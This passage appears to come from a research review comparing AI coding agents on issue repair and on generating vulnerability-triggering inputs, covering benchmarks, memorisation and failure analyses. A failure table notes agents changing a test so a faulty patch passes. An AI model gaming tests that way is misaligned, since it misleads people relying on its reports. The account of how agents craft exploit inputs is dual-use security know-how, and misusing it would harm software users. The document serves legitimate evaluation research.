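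*Resolving Java Code Repository Issues with iSWE Agent* uses more forgiving measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the correct places that the agent found, and precision is the share of its chosen places that were correct. On 128 Java issues from Multi-SWE-bench, iSWE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63% recall and 83% precision for files. For the function or class around each change, it had 36% recall and 59% precision. These rose to 44% and 68% after the editing stage, so the agent was still correcting its choice of locations while it wrote the patch. It resolved 33.6% of the issues.

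Neither system has a published line-level accuracy score, although iSWE returns line ranges. Both measures also treat the developers' patch as the only correct answer, so an agent could add a missing check in the calling function instead of the called one, pass every test, and still count as having looked in the wrong place.

iSWE spent 31.5 of its average 33.3 turns per issue on localization. That may exaggerate how much of the work is search, because its localization agent also proposes what to change at each place. For the RocketMQ issue, it had already chosen the operation that would make the method safe before the editing agent began. Much of what iSWE counts as localization is really diagnosis.

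Special search tools made little difference to what iSWE found. With only a command line, its recall and precision stayed within two points of the earlier figures, though the cost per issue rose from $1.77 to $2.06. GPT-4.1 also used ordinary search commands on the LOOP bug. At the level of individual commands, the two tasks overlap almost completely.

### Remembering a file instead of finding it

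An agent can score well on localization without searching. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue's text and the repository's name, then asked for the path of a file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the instances in SWE-bench Verified. The instances average about 764 Python files each, so a random guess would almost never be correct.

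Some of this requires no memory of the particular issue. An issue may quote a file path, and anyone familiar with Django could guess where it defines database fields. Liang and colleagues also collected 245 issues from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and pandas, whose code the models had probably also seen in training. The best accuracy on these issues was 53%. The gap suggests that models remember something specific to SWE-bench's issues or projects. Part of it may instead come from clearer issues, because OpenAI's annotators had screened the Verified issues for clarity and the others may be vaguer.

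Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found a similar effect in newer models. They showed each model SWE-bench Verified issues a piece at a time, without giving it access to the repository, and had human experts look for details that the model could not have got from the text. For every model, more than 65% of the instances showed clear signs of recall, such as the name of an affected file or function. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

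They then disguised the repositories by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering and rewriting some of the code without changing what it did, and rewording the issues. They changed the names in each issue to match the code, so keyword search still worked. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Both models also took more actions, and over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the repository, not for editing or testing. On one Django issue, an agent submitted the same patch in both versions but needed 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one.

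The new names may have been less helpful. Django's QuerySet could become LedgerSuite, which is a less helpful clue that the code deals with databases. To check whether the disguise made the tasks harder in themselves, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 issues that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise, and its actions rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. It solved only 19 issues each time, too few to rule out a modest effect on the success rate. But the much smaller increase in actions suggests that most of the extra work on the older issues came from losing familiar names.

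A high file-level score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence that an agent can navigate unfamiliar code. The 76% scored by o3 shows that a model could name a correct file for many of these issues before opening the repository. The gap between that score and SWE-Adept's 97% doesn't measure how much the search contributed, because the instances and scoring rules differ. Function-level scores on recent issues in less familiar projects would be better evidence of search ability and more relevant to vulnerability reproduction.

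Memory seems to matter less in CyberGym, though the evidence is older and less direct. Wang and colleagues compared success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier ones and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%, but with only 142 later instances, that difference could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't rule out that models benefit from a more general memory of the code. For example, a model may know from training how FFmpeg, a widely used video program, organizes its files, and use that knowledge to find a flaw disclosed later.

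## What does a triggering input demand that a code edit does not?

An agent that has found the vulnerable code still has to write an input that makes the program run that code and trigger the flaw. It can write a repair, such as the corrected length check in ReadMNGImage, without such an input.

Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, state the agent's problem as follows: from source code S and a location L, produce an input that demonstrates a vulnerability at L. One can make this more exact by following the program as it runs. On an input x, the program passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where a state is the line about to run plus everything in memory. If F is the fault condition, such as "the index is past the end of the table", then

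x triggers the flaw ⇔ for some i, sᵢ is at L and F holds in sᵢ

The program gets to L only if the input passes every check on the way. For a path with checks c₁, …, cₖ, the agent therefore needs an x that satisfies

c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ ∧ F

An input must pass the checks to reach the code and satisfy F to trigger the fault. The location matters too, because an input can satisfy a different fault condition elsewhere. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the 1,286 GLM-5.3 PoCs that passed CyberGym's test had hit a different flaw, and they could not decide about another 10. *CyberFactory* (2026) includes the location in its definition of success by counting only the target sanitizer failure as a crash.

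### The conditions in a small example

Suppose a program reads an invented picture format. A file starts with a signature and a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file that lets the program detect damage. The file then gives a mode, either "full colour" or "palette", followed by a series of records, each with a type, a length and some data. In palette mode, a colour record contains a one-byte count n and then n colours of three bytes each. The program copies these colours into a table with room for 16, without checking n.

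A file that overflows the table has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent has to know | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is correct | The exact bytes, from the code or a sample file | Reach |
| The checksum matches | How the program computes it | Reach |
| The mode is "palette" | That this early value decides which code runs later | Reach |
| The record's length is 1 + 3n | How the two fields depend on each other | Reach |
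| n is greater than 16 | The size of the table | Trigger |

A developer can fix the flaw by rejecting any n above 16 just before the copy. That edit requires only the last row.

The conditions also interact. Raising n from 16 to 17 changes one byte, but the record then needs three more bytes of data, a new length and a new checksum. If the agent doesn't update the checksum, the program rejects the file, and the agent gets the same result as if it had chosen the wrong n.

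To get the signature, checksum and length right, the agent has to reason about bytes. It has to know the order and size of the fields and, for a number that occupies several bytes, which byte comes first. To set the mode, it has to reason about program state, because the program stores the value at the start and acts on it much later. Meeting a fault condition can require both kinds of reasoning. If an earlier record set the size of the table, the agent would have to write two records that contradict each other. In a use-after-free, where a program reads a block of memory it has already freed, the agent has to make the program allocate, free and read the block in that order.

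*SyzHarness* (2026) reproduces bugs in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where an input is a sequence of calls from a program to the kernel. According to its analysis, language models are good at working out which calls to make and in what order, but fall short on the exact values that trigger the bug. *SyzHarness* therefore combines a model with a fuzzer, which can try many values quickly once the sequence is roughly right.

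*SeedSmith* (2026) has its agent write a Python script that builds the file, rather than write the bytes directly. The script often uses an existing library for images or archives, so ordinary code handles headers and checksums. The agent can revise the script for up to ten rounds. Even if none of the resulting files crashes the program, they give a fuzzer starting inputs that already pass many of the checks.

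GPT-4.1 could also write scripts, but it didn't always do so. Wang and colleagues report that in 19% of cases at Level 1, it wrote out very long inputs character by character when a short expression would have produced the same text. These inputs often exceeded its output limit and broke the command meant to create the file.

Sometimes the only difficulty is getting an input to reach the code. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one agent working on Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, suspected a fault in a function that decodes names from the Swift programming language. It had an idea of what kind of name would cause the fault but found no code that passed data from a network packet to the function. After several failed attempts, it decided a file probably could not trigger the flaw, submitted ten megabytes of zeros and gave up. The agent had only the source code and no description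 of the flaw, so it may have picked a function that no file can reach.

### Does a longer PoC mean a harder task?

Wang and colleagues grouped CyberGym's instances by the length of the stored PoC and compared how often two models from 2025 succeeded at Level 1:

| Length of the stored PoC in bytes | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| 10 to 99 | 11.1% | 22.9% |
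| 100 to 999 | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 or more | 2.7% | 12.3% |

They use PoC length as a rough measure of difficulty, taking a longer PoC as a sign that the program has more complex rules for reading its input. The top of the table fits this reading. A file of fewer than ten bytes has little room for signatures, checksums and records, so it has few conditions to meet, and an agent can try many variants. But the models' overall success rates imply that the shortest group contains only about 6% of the instances, while 65.7% have a stored PoC of more than 100 bytes.

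Beyond 100 bytes, a PoC's length predicts very little about whether a model will succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the longest PoCs than on those of a few thousand bytes, and GPT-4.1's results barely changed until the longest PoCs. If length itself made the task hard, success rates should have kept falling as the files became a thousand times longer.

One reason may be that the stored PoC need not be the shortest input that works. OSS-Fuzz found it by randomly changing inputs, which can leave thousands of irrelevant bytes in the file. Desai and colleagues noticed that their agent's PoCs often differed in length from the stored ones. A long input may also be one value repeated many times, which takes one line of code to write, while a 60-byte input could need a correct checksum.

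The input's length matters even less when the agent can start from a sample file. In one run, GPT-4.1 copied an image from the project's own tests, changed it with a script and triggered the flaw. The image already met most of the conditions for reaching the flawed code, regardless of its length. Claude Sonnet 4 generated one new file after another and failed at the same task.

The type of memory error made only a modest difference to Claude Sonnet 4's success rate. It reproduced 17.9% of the reads past the end of a heap block and 15.5% of the use-after-free reads, although a use-after-free needs events in a particular order. Across the ten most common types, its success rate ranged from 10.6% to 25.0%, but both extremes come from groups of fewer than 70 instances. This is weak evidence that reaching the fault was a bigger obstacle than the type of fault.

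More attempts within a run did not help much either. Most of Claude Sonnet 4's successes came between steps 20 and 80, with a peak before step 50. Nearly half of its runs ended near the 100-step limit without a working PoC.

Newer models have largely overcome whatever made the longer PoCs hard. GLM-5.3 passes 85.3% of all instances, so even if it passed every instance with a stored PoC of up to 100 bytes, it must have passed at least 78% of the longer ones. This minimum falls to 68% if the PoC must hit the intended flaw. In 2025, neither model in the table exceeded 15% in any of the longer groups.

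Part of the improvement may come from better reasoning before the first attempt. *Feyospace-v1* attributes its gain on CyberGym to more targeted inputs rather than repeated probing, based on manual inspection of its runs.

### Why agents failed with the crash report in hand

The agents in SEC-bench had a sanitizer report, so their failures reflect difficulty writing inputs more than difficulty finding code. Lee and colleagues argue that triggering most of these flaws takes precisely placed bytes, which requires reasoning about memory layout and the execution path. Models learn mainly from text and source code, and Lee and colleagues think this leaves them poorly prepared for byte-level work.

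They also name three practical reasons for failure. Codebases often spread the relevant data flow over many files, so the agents had trouble tracing how a value got from the input to the fault. The agents often produced long, irrelevant output, such as build logs, which buried the information they needed. The agents also didn't use a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program to inspect its memory.

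Long output can hurt an agent in either task, and Lee and colleagues also blame overloaded context for runs in which an agent produced no patch. The other two reasons concern PoCs more directly. In the picture format above, a debugger would show whether the program had rejected the checksum, chosen the wrong mode or copied too few colours. A developer doesn't need this information to add the missing check. Lee and colleagues do not say how often each reason applied, so we can't tell which mattered most.

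A similar difficulty arose in building the benchmark, which used one agent to compile each program, another to obtain a working PoC, and a third to prepare a patch. The PoC agent succeeded in 39.4% of the cases that reached it, and the patching agent in 69.2%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the patching agent saw only cases with a working PoC and could often draw on the developers' own fix. The PoC agent could also use material from bug reports, but this was sometimes missing, wrong or out of date.

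The input format explains only part of the difficulty. PHP and mruby are both interpreters, programs that run code written in a particular language, but the PoC agent succeeded in 78.8% of the mruby cases and 9.7% of the PHP cases. Lee and colleagues point to PHP's size and complex internals, and describe mruby's vulnerabilities as well documented.

### Adding program analysis

When a PoC fails, an agent in CyberGym usually learns only that the program did not crash. A file that failed at the signature can produce the same exit code as one that missed the fault by one byte. *Mastermind* (2026) addresses this during training by rewarding intermediate milestones, such as 1.5 points for constructing a PoC file, 2.5 for submitting it and 12 for reproducing the flaw. However, the early milestones reward the agent's actions rather than how far its file got through the program.

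PAGENT, the system by Desai and colleagues, receives the source code, the build instructions and the location of the suspected flaw. Since the location is given, the experiment mostly isolates the work of reaching and triggering the flaw.

PAGENT begins with static analysis, which examines the code without running it. It maps which functions can call which others, starting from the program's entry points, and discards any function that can't be reached from them. Some calls don't name their target because the program chooses the function while running. For these, PAGENT includes every function whose argument and return types match. This produces some false routes but makes PAGENT less likely to miss a real one.

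It then applies rules for 12 kinds of flaw, such as buffer overflows and division by zero. For the chosen location, the report gives a chain of calls from an entry point and a condition that the PoC has to violate, such as an index staying within a table. These correspond to the reach and trigger parts of the problem. But the analysis does not work out the checks along the chain, so the agent still has to read the code and find values that pass them.

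The agent writes an input, and PAGENT runs the program on it with a sanitizer. If the program doesn't crash, PAGENT gives the agent data recorded during the run (dynamic analysis): how long the run took, which entry point it used and how much of each function it executed. A very short run suggests that an early check rejected the input.

Desai and colleagues illustrate this with a flaw in GNU Binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. The flaw is in the code that translates instructions for the TIC30 processor back into readable form. The agent's input selected TIC4X, a related processor with its own code. The coverage report showed that the TIC30 code had not run, so the agent changed the value that selects the processor and triggered the flaw. In another case, the agent saw that only about 10% of a function had run and inferred that it had put an end marker in the wrong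 place.

The test used 203 CyberGym vulnerabilities from ten projects, with just over half from Binutils. PAGENT with DeepSeek 3.2 succeeded on 64.6% according to the paper's text, but the per-project counts add up to 130 vulnerabilities, or 64.0%. The strongest baseline, a GPT-5 agent that had the description and stack trace but no program analysis, succeeded on 56, or 27.6%.

The two systems use different models, so comparing PAGENT with versions of itself that lack some parts is a better test of the method. With the older DeepSeek 3.1, adding static analysis raised the number of PoCs by 133% over the same agent without any analysis. With DeepSeek 3.2, the gain was 58%. Removing dynamic analysis from the full system reduced the number of PoCs by about 25% with the older model and 42% with the newer one. The stronger model apparently needed less help finding a route but made better use of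 reports on what had gone wrong, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

PAGENT also has an easier rule for success than CyberGym. It counts a PoC that crashes the vulnerable program, even if the PoC also crashes the patched one. Desai and colleagues checked some crashes by hand. They report 32 cases in which the patched version crashed too, and suspect that coverage reports led the agent to explore code near the target, where it sometimes ran into another flaw. If all 32 were among the 130 successes, CyberGym's rule would leave 98, or 48%.

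### Separating the approach from the code

When an agent's PoC fails, the cause may be a mistake in the code or an approach that can't work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, argue that most agents treat these failures alike, so they use up their budget refining an approach that can't work or abandon a good one because of a typo.

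The Cve2PoC system starts by planning. It extracts the type of flaw and the affected functions from the CVE description, searches the source code for them, and decides how to attack the flaw and what would count as success. It then writes and runs a proof of concept (PoC). If the PoC fails, a language model scores the quality of the code from −1 to 1 and the approach from 0 to 10. Cve2PoC repairs or rewrites the code if the approach looks sound, and returns to planning if it looks wrong. It allows at most three rounds of planning and five of code repair, within ten minutes.

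Liu and colleagues tested it on 387 vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages from SecBench.js and on 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python from PatchEval. They ran every system with DeepSeek-V3.2:

| System | SecBench.js | PatchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Cve2PoC | 82.9% | 54.3% |
| CAI, an agent framework for security work | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| OpenHands | 55.8% | 22.2% |
| PoCGen, built for JavaScript packages | 7.8% | Not tested |

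PoCGen's result warrants caution because Liu and colleagues themselves mention an earlier success rate of 77% on JavaScript packages. The difference may come from the setup or the choice of model. Cve2PoC did not lead on every type of vulnerability. On path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, it succeeded in 46.2% of cases and CAI in 71.2%.

Removing parts of Cve2PoC gave these results on SecBench.js:

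| Version | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 82.9% | |
| No planning | 53.7% | −29.2 |
| No scoring of failures, only plain retries | 59.7% | −23.2 |
| No record of earlier attempts | 72.1% | −10.8 |
| No language model to judge success | 75.2% | −7.7 |

Planning mattered most, and removing it also changed why the system failed. The complete system failed mainly because of mistakes in the code it wrote. Without planning, it mostly chose the wrong kind of attack or misunderstood the flaw. So writing a PoC involves at least two abilities that can fail separately.

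The example that Liu and colleagues describe in detail is less convincing, because returning to planning helped Cve2PoC get past a problem with its environment rather than correct a mistaken idea about the flaw. In its first attempt at a flaw in a small JavaScript package, Cve2PoC reached the vulnerable code without the intended effect. It then failed to load the package, and the next two attempts made no progress. The fifth succeeded after Cve2PoC switched to an environment that was already set up.

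We can't compare 82.9% with scores on CyberGym. In a JavaScript package, the PoC can often call the vulnerable function directly, which removes most of the work of reaching it. The check for success also differs: Cve2PoC checks whether the PoC ran without errors, then searches its output for a success message or other evidence, using a language model when the result is unclear. Liu and colleagues say that a proper PoC should fail on the patched version, but their measure of success does not require this. Because the language model helps judge success, removing it changes both the agent's feedback and how it is scored, so some of the 7.7 points may reflect more generous marking.

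A success message is weak evidence when the PoC itself prints it. *PoC-Gym* told its agent to print the message only after checking for the expected effect. But without dataflow traces, the system accepted any PoC that ran normally and printed the message, without checking whether the PoC had reached the vulnerable code.

### When the input is a sequence of requests

A web application keeps information between requests, such as who has logged in, which settings are active and what is in the database. A PoC may therefore need several requests in the right order. If σ₀ is the application's initial state and r₁, …, rₙ are the requests, each request takes the application to a new state:

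σᵢ = step(σᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

The PoC succeeds if the final state or the responses show something the application should have prevented. The byte-level problems mostly disappear because requests are largely text, but the agent has to reason about accounts, permissions and settings instead.

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied this task on the 40 web vulnerabilities collected by Zhu and colleagues. Its system, also called AXE, received the source code, a running copy of the application, the general type of weakness and its location in the code. One agent planned, another read the code and a third sent requests. With GPT-4o, now an old model, AXE exploited 12 of the 40 vulnerabilities within five runs. A single agent with the same information exploited seven, and a version of AXE without the code, weakness type or location exploited four.

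Sajadi and colleagues then read the records of 25 failures and looked for the causes. A run could have more than one:

| Cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the flaw allows | 15 (60%) |
| Chose the wrong entry point or form of request | 11 (44%) |
| Did not meet the preconditions | 11 (44%) |
| Built the request badly or used wrong values | 6 (24%) |
| Repeated failed actions or ran out of budget | 5 (20%) |

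The missing preconditions included logging in with the right role, turning on a setting and sending an earlier request. In one application, the agent had to relax a restriction before it could reach the flaw, but it kept requesting the vulnerable function directly even though the responses showed that the restriction was still active. Reaching the flaw was a common problem here, as it was with files, but the obstacles were application rules rather than file formats. Wrong values were less common, partly because AXE could use existing tools to generate correct ones for some kinds of flaw.

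A sanitizer cannot detect most of these attacks, because the application doesn't misuse memory. Liu and colleagues point out that a response that leaks data may look normal, and that a login that bypasses the password check may look like any other login. Researchers therefore have to define the forbidden result for each kind of attack and check for it afterwards. In Sajadi and colleagues' tests, a separate program checked for results such as a changed database, a file the attacker should not have been able to read, or an account with new privileges.

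This demand is greatest for logic flaws, where the program runs as written but the code allows something it shouldn't. The same request can be legitimate from an administrator and a breach from a visitor, so the fault condition depends on what the developers meant to allow. The agent has to work that out from the code, the documentation or the report, and whoever builds the test has to write it as a check. Wang and colleagues left logic flaws out of CyberGym because its scoring depends on sanitizers, and list them as future work.

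## What does a code edit demand that a triggering input does not?

Almost every edit made to resolve an issue requires an agent to work out what the developers intended, as exploiting a logic flaw does. A sanitizer can detect the memory error that a PoC causes, but no tool can confirm how a program should behave after a fix.

If I(x) is the set of results that the developers would accept for an input x, and C′ is the program after the patch, then

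the patch is correct ⇔ for every valid input x, C′(x) is in I(x)

A PoC needs only one failing input, but a correct patch has to work for every valid input, including those that worked before. The agent can't try them all, and it has to infer I(x) from an issue that may describe a single wrong result.

### The steps inside an edit

*SWE-agent* (2024) divides issue resolution into localization, editing and testing. Editing has several steps of its own. The agent must infer the intended behaviour, choose where to make the change, write code that runs and fits the project, and keep everything else working. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, describe failures at each step. (This is a different team from the one behind Cve2PoC.)

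A patch may have to handle cases the issue doesn't mention, while a PoC needs only one input that triggers the vulnerability. One Django issue reported that password reset tokens stayed valid after a user changed their email address. An agent's patch read the user's "email" field. But Django lets each project define its own user model, in which that field may have another name, so a correct patch has to look up the name first.

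The issue can also point to the wrong place. In an issue for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user proposed a detailed but mistaken solution. The agent followed it and changed how the program wraps its output, but the cause was an earlier step that converted the input too soon.

Even an accurate crash report can leave open where the code should be fixed. A function in sympy crashed when it received an empty list of values, and the agent changed that function to accept an empty list. The proper fix was in another file, in the calling function, which should have checked the list before passing it on. Someone writing a PoC only needs to trigger the crash and doesn't have to work out which function is at fault.

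Sometimes an edit at any of several places in the code can resolve an issue. Liu and colleagues found 13 issues that developers had fixed by changing several files and that a tool called Agentless also resolved. In 12 of them, Agentless changed only one file and still passed the tests.

Writing the code may take knowledge that the repository doesn't contain. For one issue, Django had to pass security settings to psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program. The agent sent them as command-line arguments, but psql reads them from environment variables. A PoC can also depend on unfamiliar rules, such as a file format, but the program under test usually contains the code that enforces them.

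Finally, a fix can break something that worked before. In another Django issue, an agent removed a check that was too strict, and the program then misclassified empty directories.

### Where 150 failed issues went wrong

Liu and colleagues studied three tools that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. OpenHands and Tools + Claude are agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Agentless follows a fixed sequence and does not repeatedly test and revise. The tools still resolved similar shares of SWE-bench Verified, with OpenHands at 53.0%, Tools + Claude at 49.0% and Agentless at 50.8%.

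At least one tool had failed on 329 of the 500 issues. Liu and colleagues drew 150 of these at random, and two annotators read the record of each case independently. They could give a case several labels, and ended up with 342 failures in nine categories:

| Phase | Categories of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Following a misleading issue; relying on superficial matches | Searching for a word from the issue and editing the wrong file |
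| Repair | Poor strategy; errors in the details; incomplete repair; copying a bad suggestion | Catching an error and carrying on, without fixing its cause |
| Checking | Failing to run or interpret tests; unproductive attempts; losing track of the task | Changing a test so that a faulty patch passes |

The tools' designs affected where they failed. Agentless made localization errors in 51.3% of the issues it failed. The two agents more often went wrong while checking and revising: OpenHands made such errors in 49.1% of its failed issues, and Tools + Claude in 51.7%. Agentless could not make these errors because it has no checking and revising phase. The percentages overlap because a single issue can contain errors from several phases.

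Checking errors were more common on harder issues, rising for OpenHands from 27% on easy issues to 64% on hard ones. Still, Liu and colleagues conclude that implementing the fix was the main bottleneck for all three tools. This fits He and Roy's results, in which agents often found the right functions but still failed to resolve the issue.

The annotators attributed about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, such as persisting with a plan that had already failed, 25% to missing knowledge, and 10% to trouble with the environment. The tools resolved 55% to 58% of issues where the developers had changed one file, but only 11% to 25% of those where they had changed more than one.

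Liu and colleagues then added a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review the first one's plans and progress. The pair resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to resolve. OpenHands with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and no reviewer resolved only seven, so luck on a second attempt probably doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the reviewer's instructions listed the types of failure the team had found in these same issues, so the instructions may help less on new ones.

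### When the edit does not apply

An agent may know what to change and still fail to make the edit. Many scaffolds use a find-and-replace tool that requires the agent to reproduce the old text exactly, so one wrong space makes the edit fail. Rewriting the whole file avoids this problem but uses more tokens and makes new mistakes more likely in long files.

In *SWE-Edit*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how often edits went through without a formatting error. They then gave the main model two GPT-5-mini helpers. One returns only the relevant parts of a file, and the other turns a plain-language instruction into an edit.

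| Main model | Successful edits, before and after | Issues resolved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4% → 96.9% | 69.9% → 72.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% → 93.9% | 56.7% → 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% → 94.8% | 58.8% → 62.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% → 95.9% | 63.3% → 64.9% |

Editing errors were common for three of the four models, but removing most of them resolved only a few more issues. An agent can usually retry a failed edit, so the error wastes time but doesn't determine whether the issue is resolved. GPT-5 averaged 2.86 edits per issue, with about one failed edit for every five issues.

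The GPT-5 results come from three runs on all 500 issues. The other models had two runs on 100 issues, so their gains amount to a few issues. Some of the improvement came from the file-reading helper. With only the editing helper, 96.1% of GPT-5's edits succeeded and it resolved 71.3% of issues.

Creating a PoC file can fail in a similar way. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote inputs so long that they broke its own command. But a new file, unlike an edit, does not have to match existing text.

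### Tests that reject correct patches

Brand and Denain conclude that SWE-bench Verified mainly measures whether a model can navigate a Python codebase and fix small, well-defined problems. OpenAI's annotators removed unclear issues, so inferring the intended behaviour is easier here than in much ordinary programming. The score also depends on the scaffold, as GPT-4o resolved 23% of issues with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless.

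The tests can also misjudge a patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct only if it meets the actual requirement. A test that accepts only some of the results in I(x) can reject a correct patch. A set of tests can also accept a wrong patch if it never tries an input that exposes the mistake.

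In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was invalid because of unclear issues or overly restrictive tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave a higher figure, 59.4%, but only for the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI had audited. OpenAI chose those problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

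The published percentages imply these counts:

| Defect | Problems | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other defects | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

If the audit is right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is defective. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 problems, but it is probably far below 59.4%, because o3 solved those 362 consistently. OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account also includes faulty problem descriptions and miscellaneous defects.

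An issue from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is an example of the first kind of defect. The issue is a request for diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such cases when they built SWE-bench but missed this one.

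The second kind appears in a sympy problem whose tests come from a pull request that fixed three issues. The agent sees only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) offers some evidence that wrongful rejections are less common. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. Both findings could also be right, because a patch that fails a defective test may have other faults.

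OpenAI's second reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the issue alone. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of Django. A test that requires a particular implementation can therefore favor a model that saw the developers' patch in training over one that is better at writing patches.

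OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice after another audit. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" as well, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

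CyberGym has no close counterpart to a test that requires one implementation, because it never compares the agent's file with the stored PoC.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies. One found that 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. The other manually analyzed 251 patches generated by SWE-agent with GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed.

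Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher figure with stronger tests. They used a language model to add tests for nearby code that the existing tests missed around each fix. The model then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

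In one Django task, the program has to pass a database password through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches don't. Those 25 passed the original test because its password was already text. They failed when Yu and colleagues added tests with other types of password, such as whole numbers.

It is debatable whether all 25 patches were wrong. The issue is a request for the environment variable and, at least in Yu and colleagues' summary, does not mention numeric passwords. OpenAI's reviewers might have said that the new test checks behaviour outside the issue. Yu and colleagues tried to loosen tests that depended too closely on the developers' patch, but relied on language models to decide which alternatives were equivalent. Wu and colleagues warn that extra tests can catch missed faults but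 also reject valid alternatives.

Human reviewers apply standards that tests don't measure. METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. Some patches did not solve the issue or broke other code, and others were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

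The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches their projects had already merged. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so current models may do better. A PoC gets no such review, and even an untidy file succeeds if it triggers the right flaw.

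### Repairing a vulnerability

Security patches require the same steps. Lee and colleagues sorted the failed repairs in SEC-bench into four types:

| Type | Usual cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | The agent reads so much code that it exhausts its token budget | Common for Aider, another scaffold, with GPT-4o |
| Malformed patch | Repeated attempts make the patch very large | OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines where two other scaffolds changed fewer than 10 |
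| Compilation error | The new code contains defects such as mismatched types | Common for SWE-agent, especially with o3-mini |
| Ineffective patch | The agent misidentifies the root cause | SWE-agent blamed one file, but the reference patch changed three |

Malformed patches made up 62.18% of OpenHands' failures. Aider had none because it makes its changes through Git, which tracks versions of code and produces correctly formatted patches. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the scaffold. Only the last type of failure involved code that compiled but left the flaw in place.

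These results date from 2025, when the best agent repaired 34.0% of SEC-bench's vulnerabilities. In the patch-only setting of CyberGym-E2E, a different benchmark, GPT-5.4 later repaired 87.1%.

SEC-bench does not test whether a patch breaks anything else, but CyberGym-E2E does. Its end-to-end results make it possible to calculate how many of the patches that stopped the agent's own crash then failed the project's tests:

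| Model | Crash stopped | Tests also passed | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.9% | 19.2% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 22.0% | 20.7% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.6% | 22.6% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 37.9% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 43.8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.2% | 65.9% | 0.5% |

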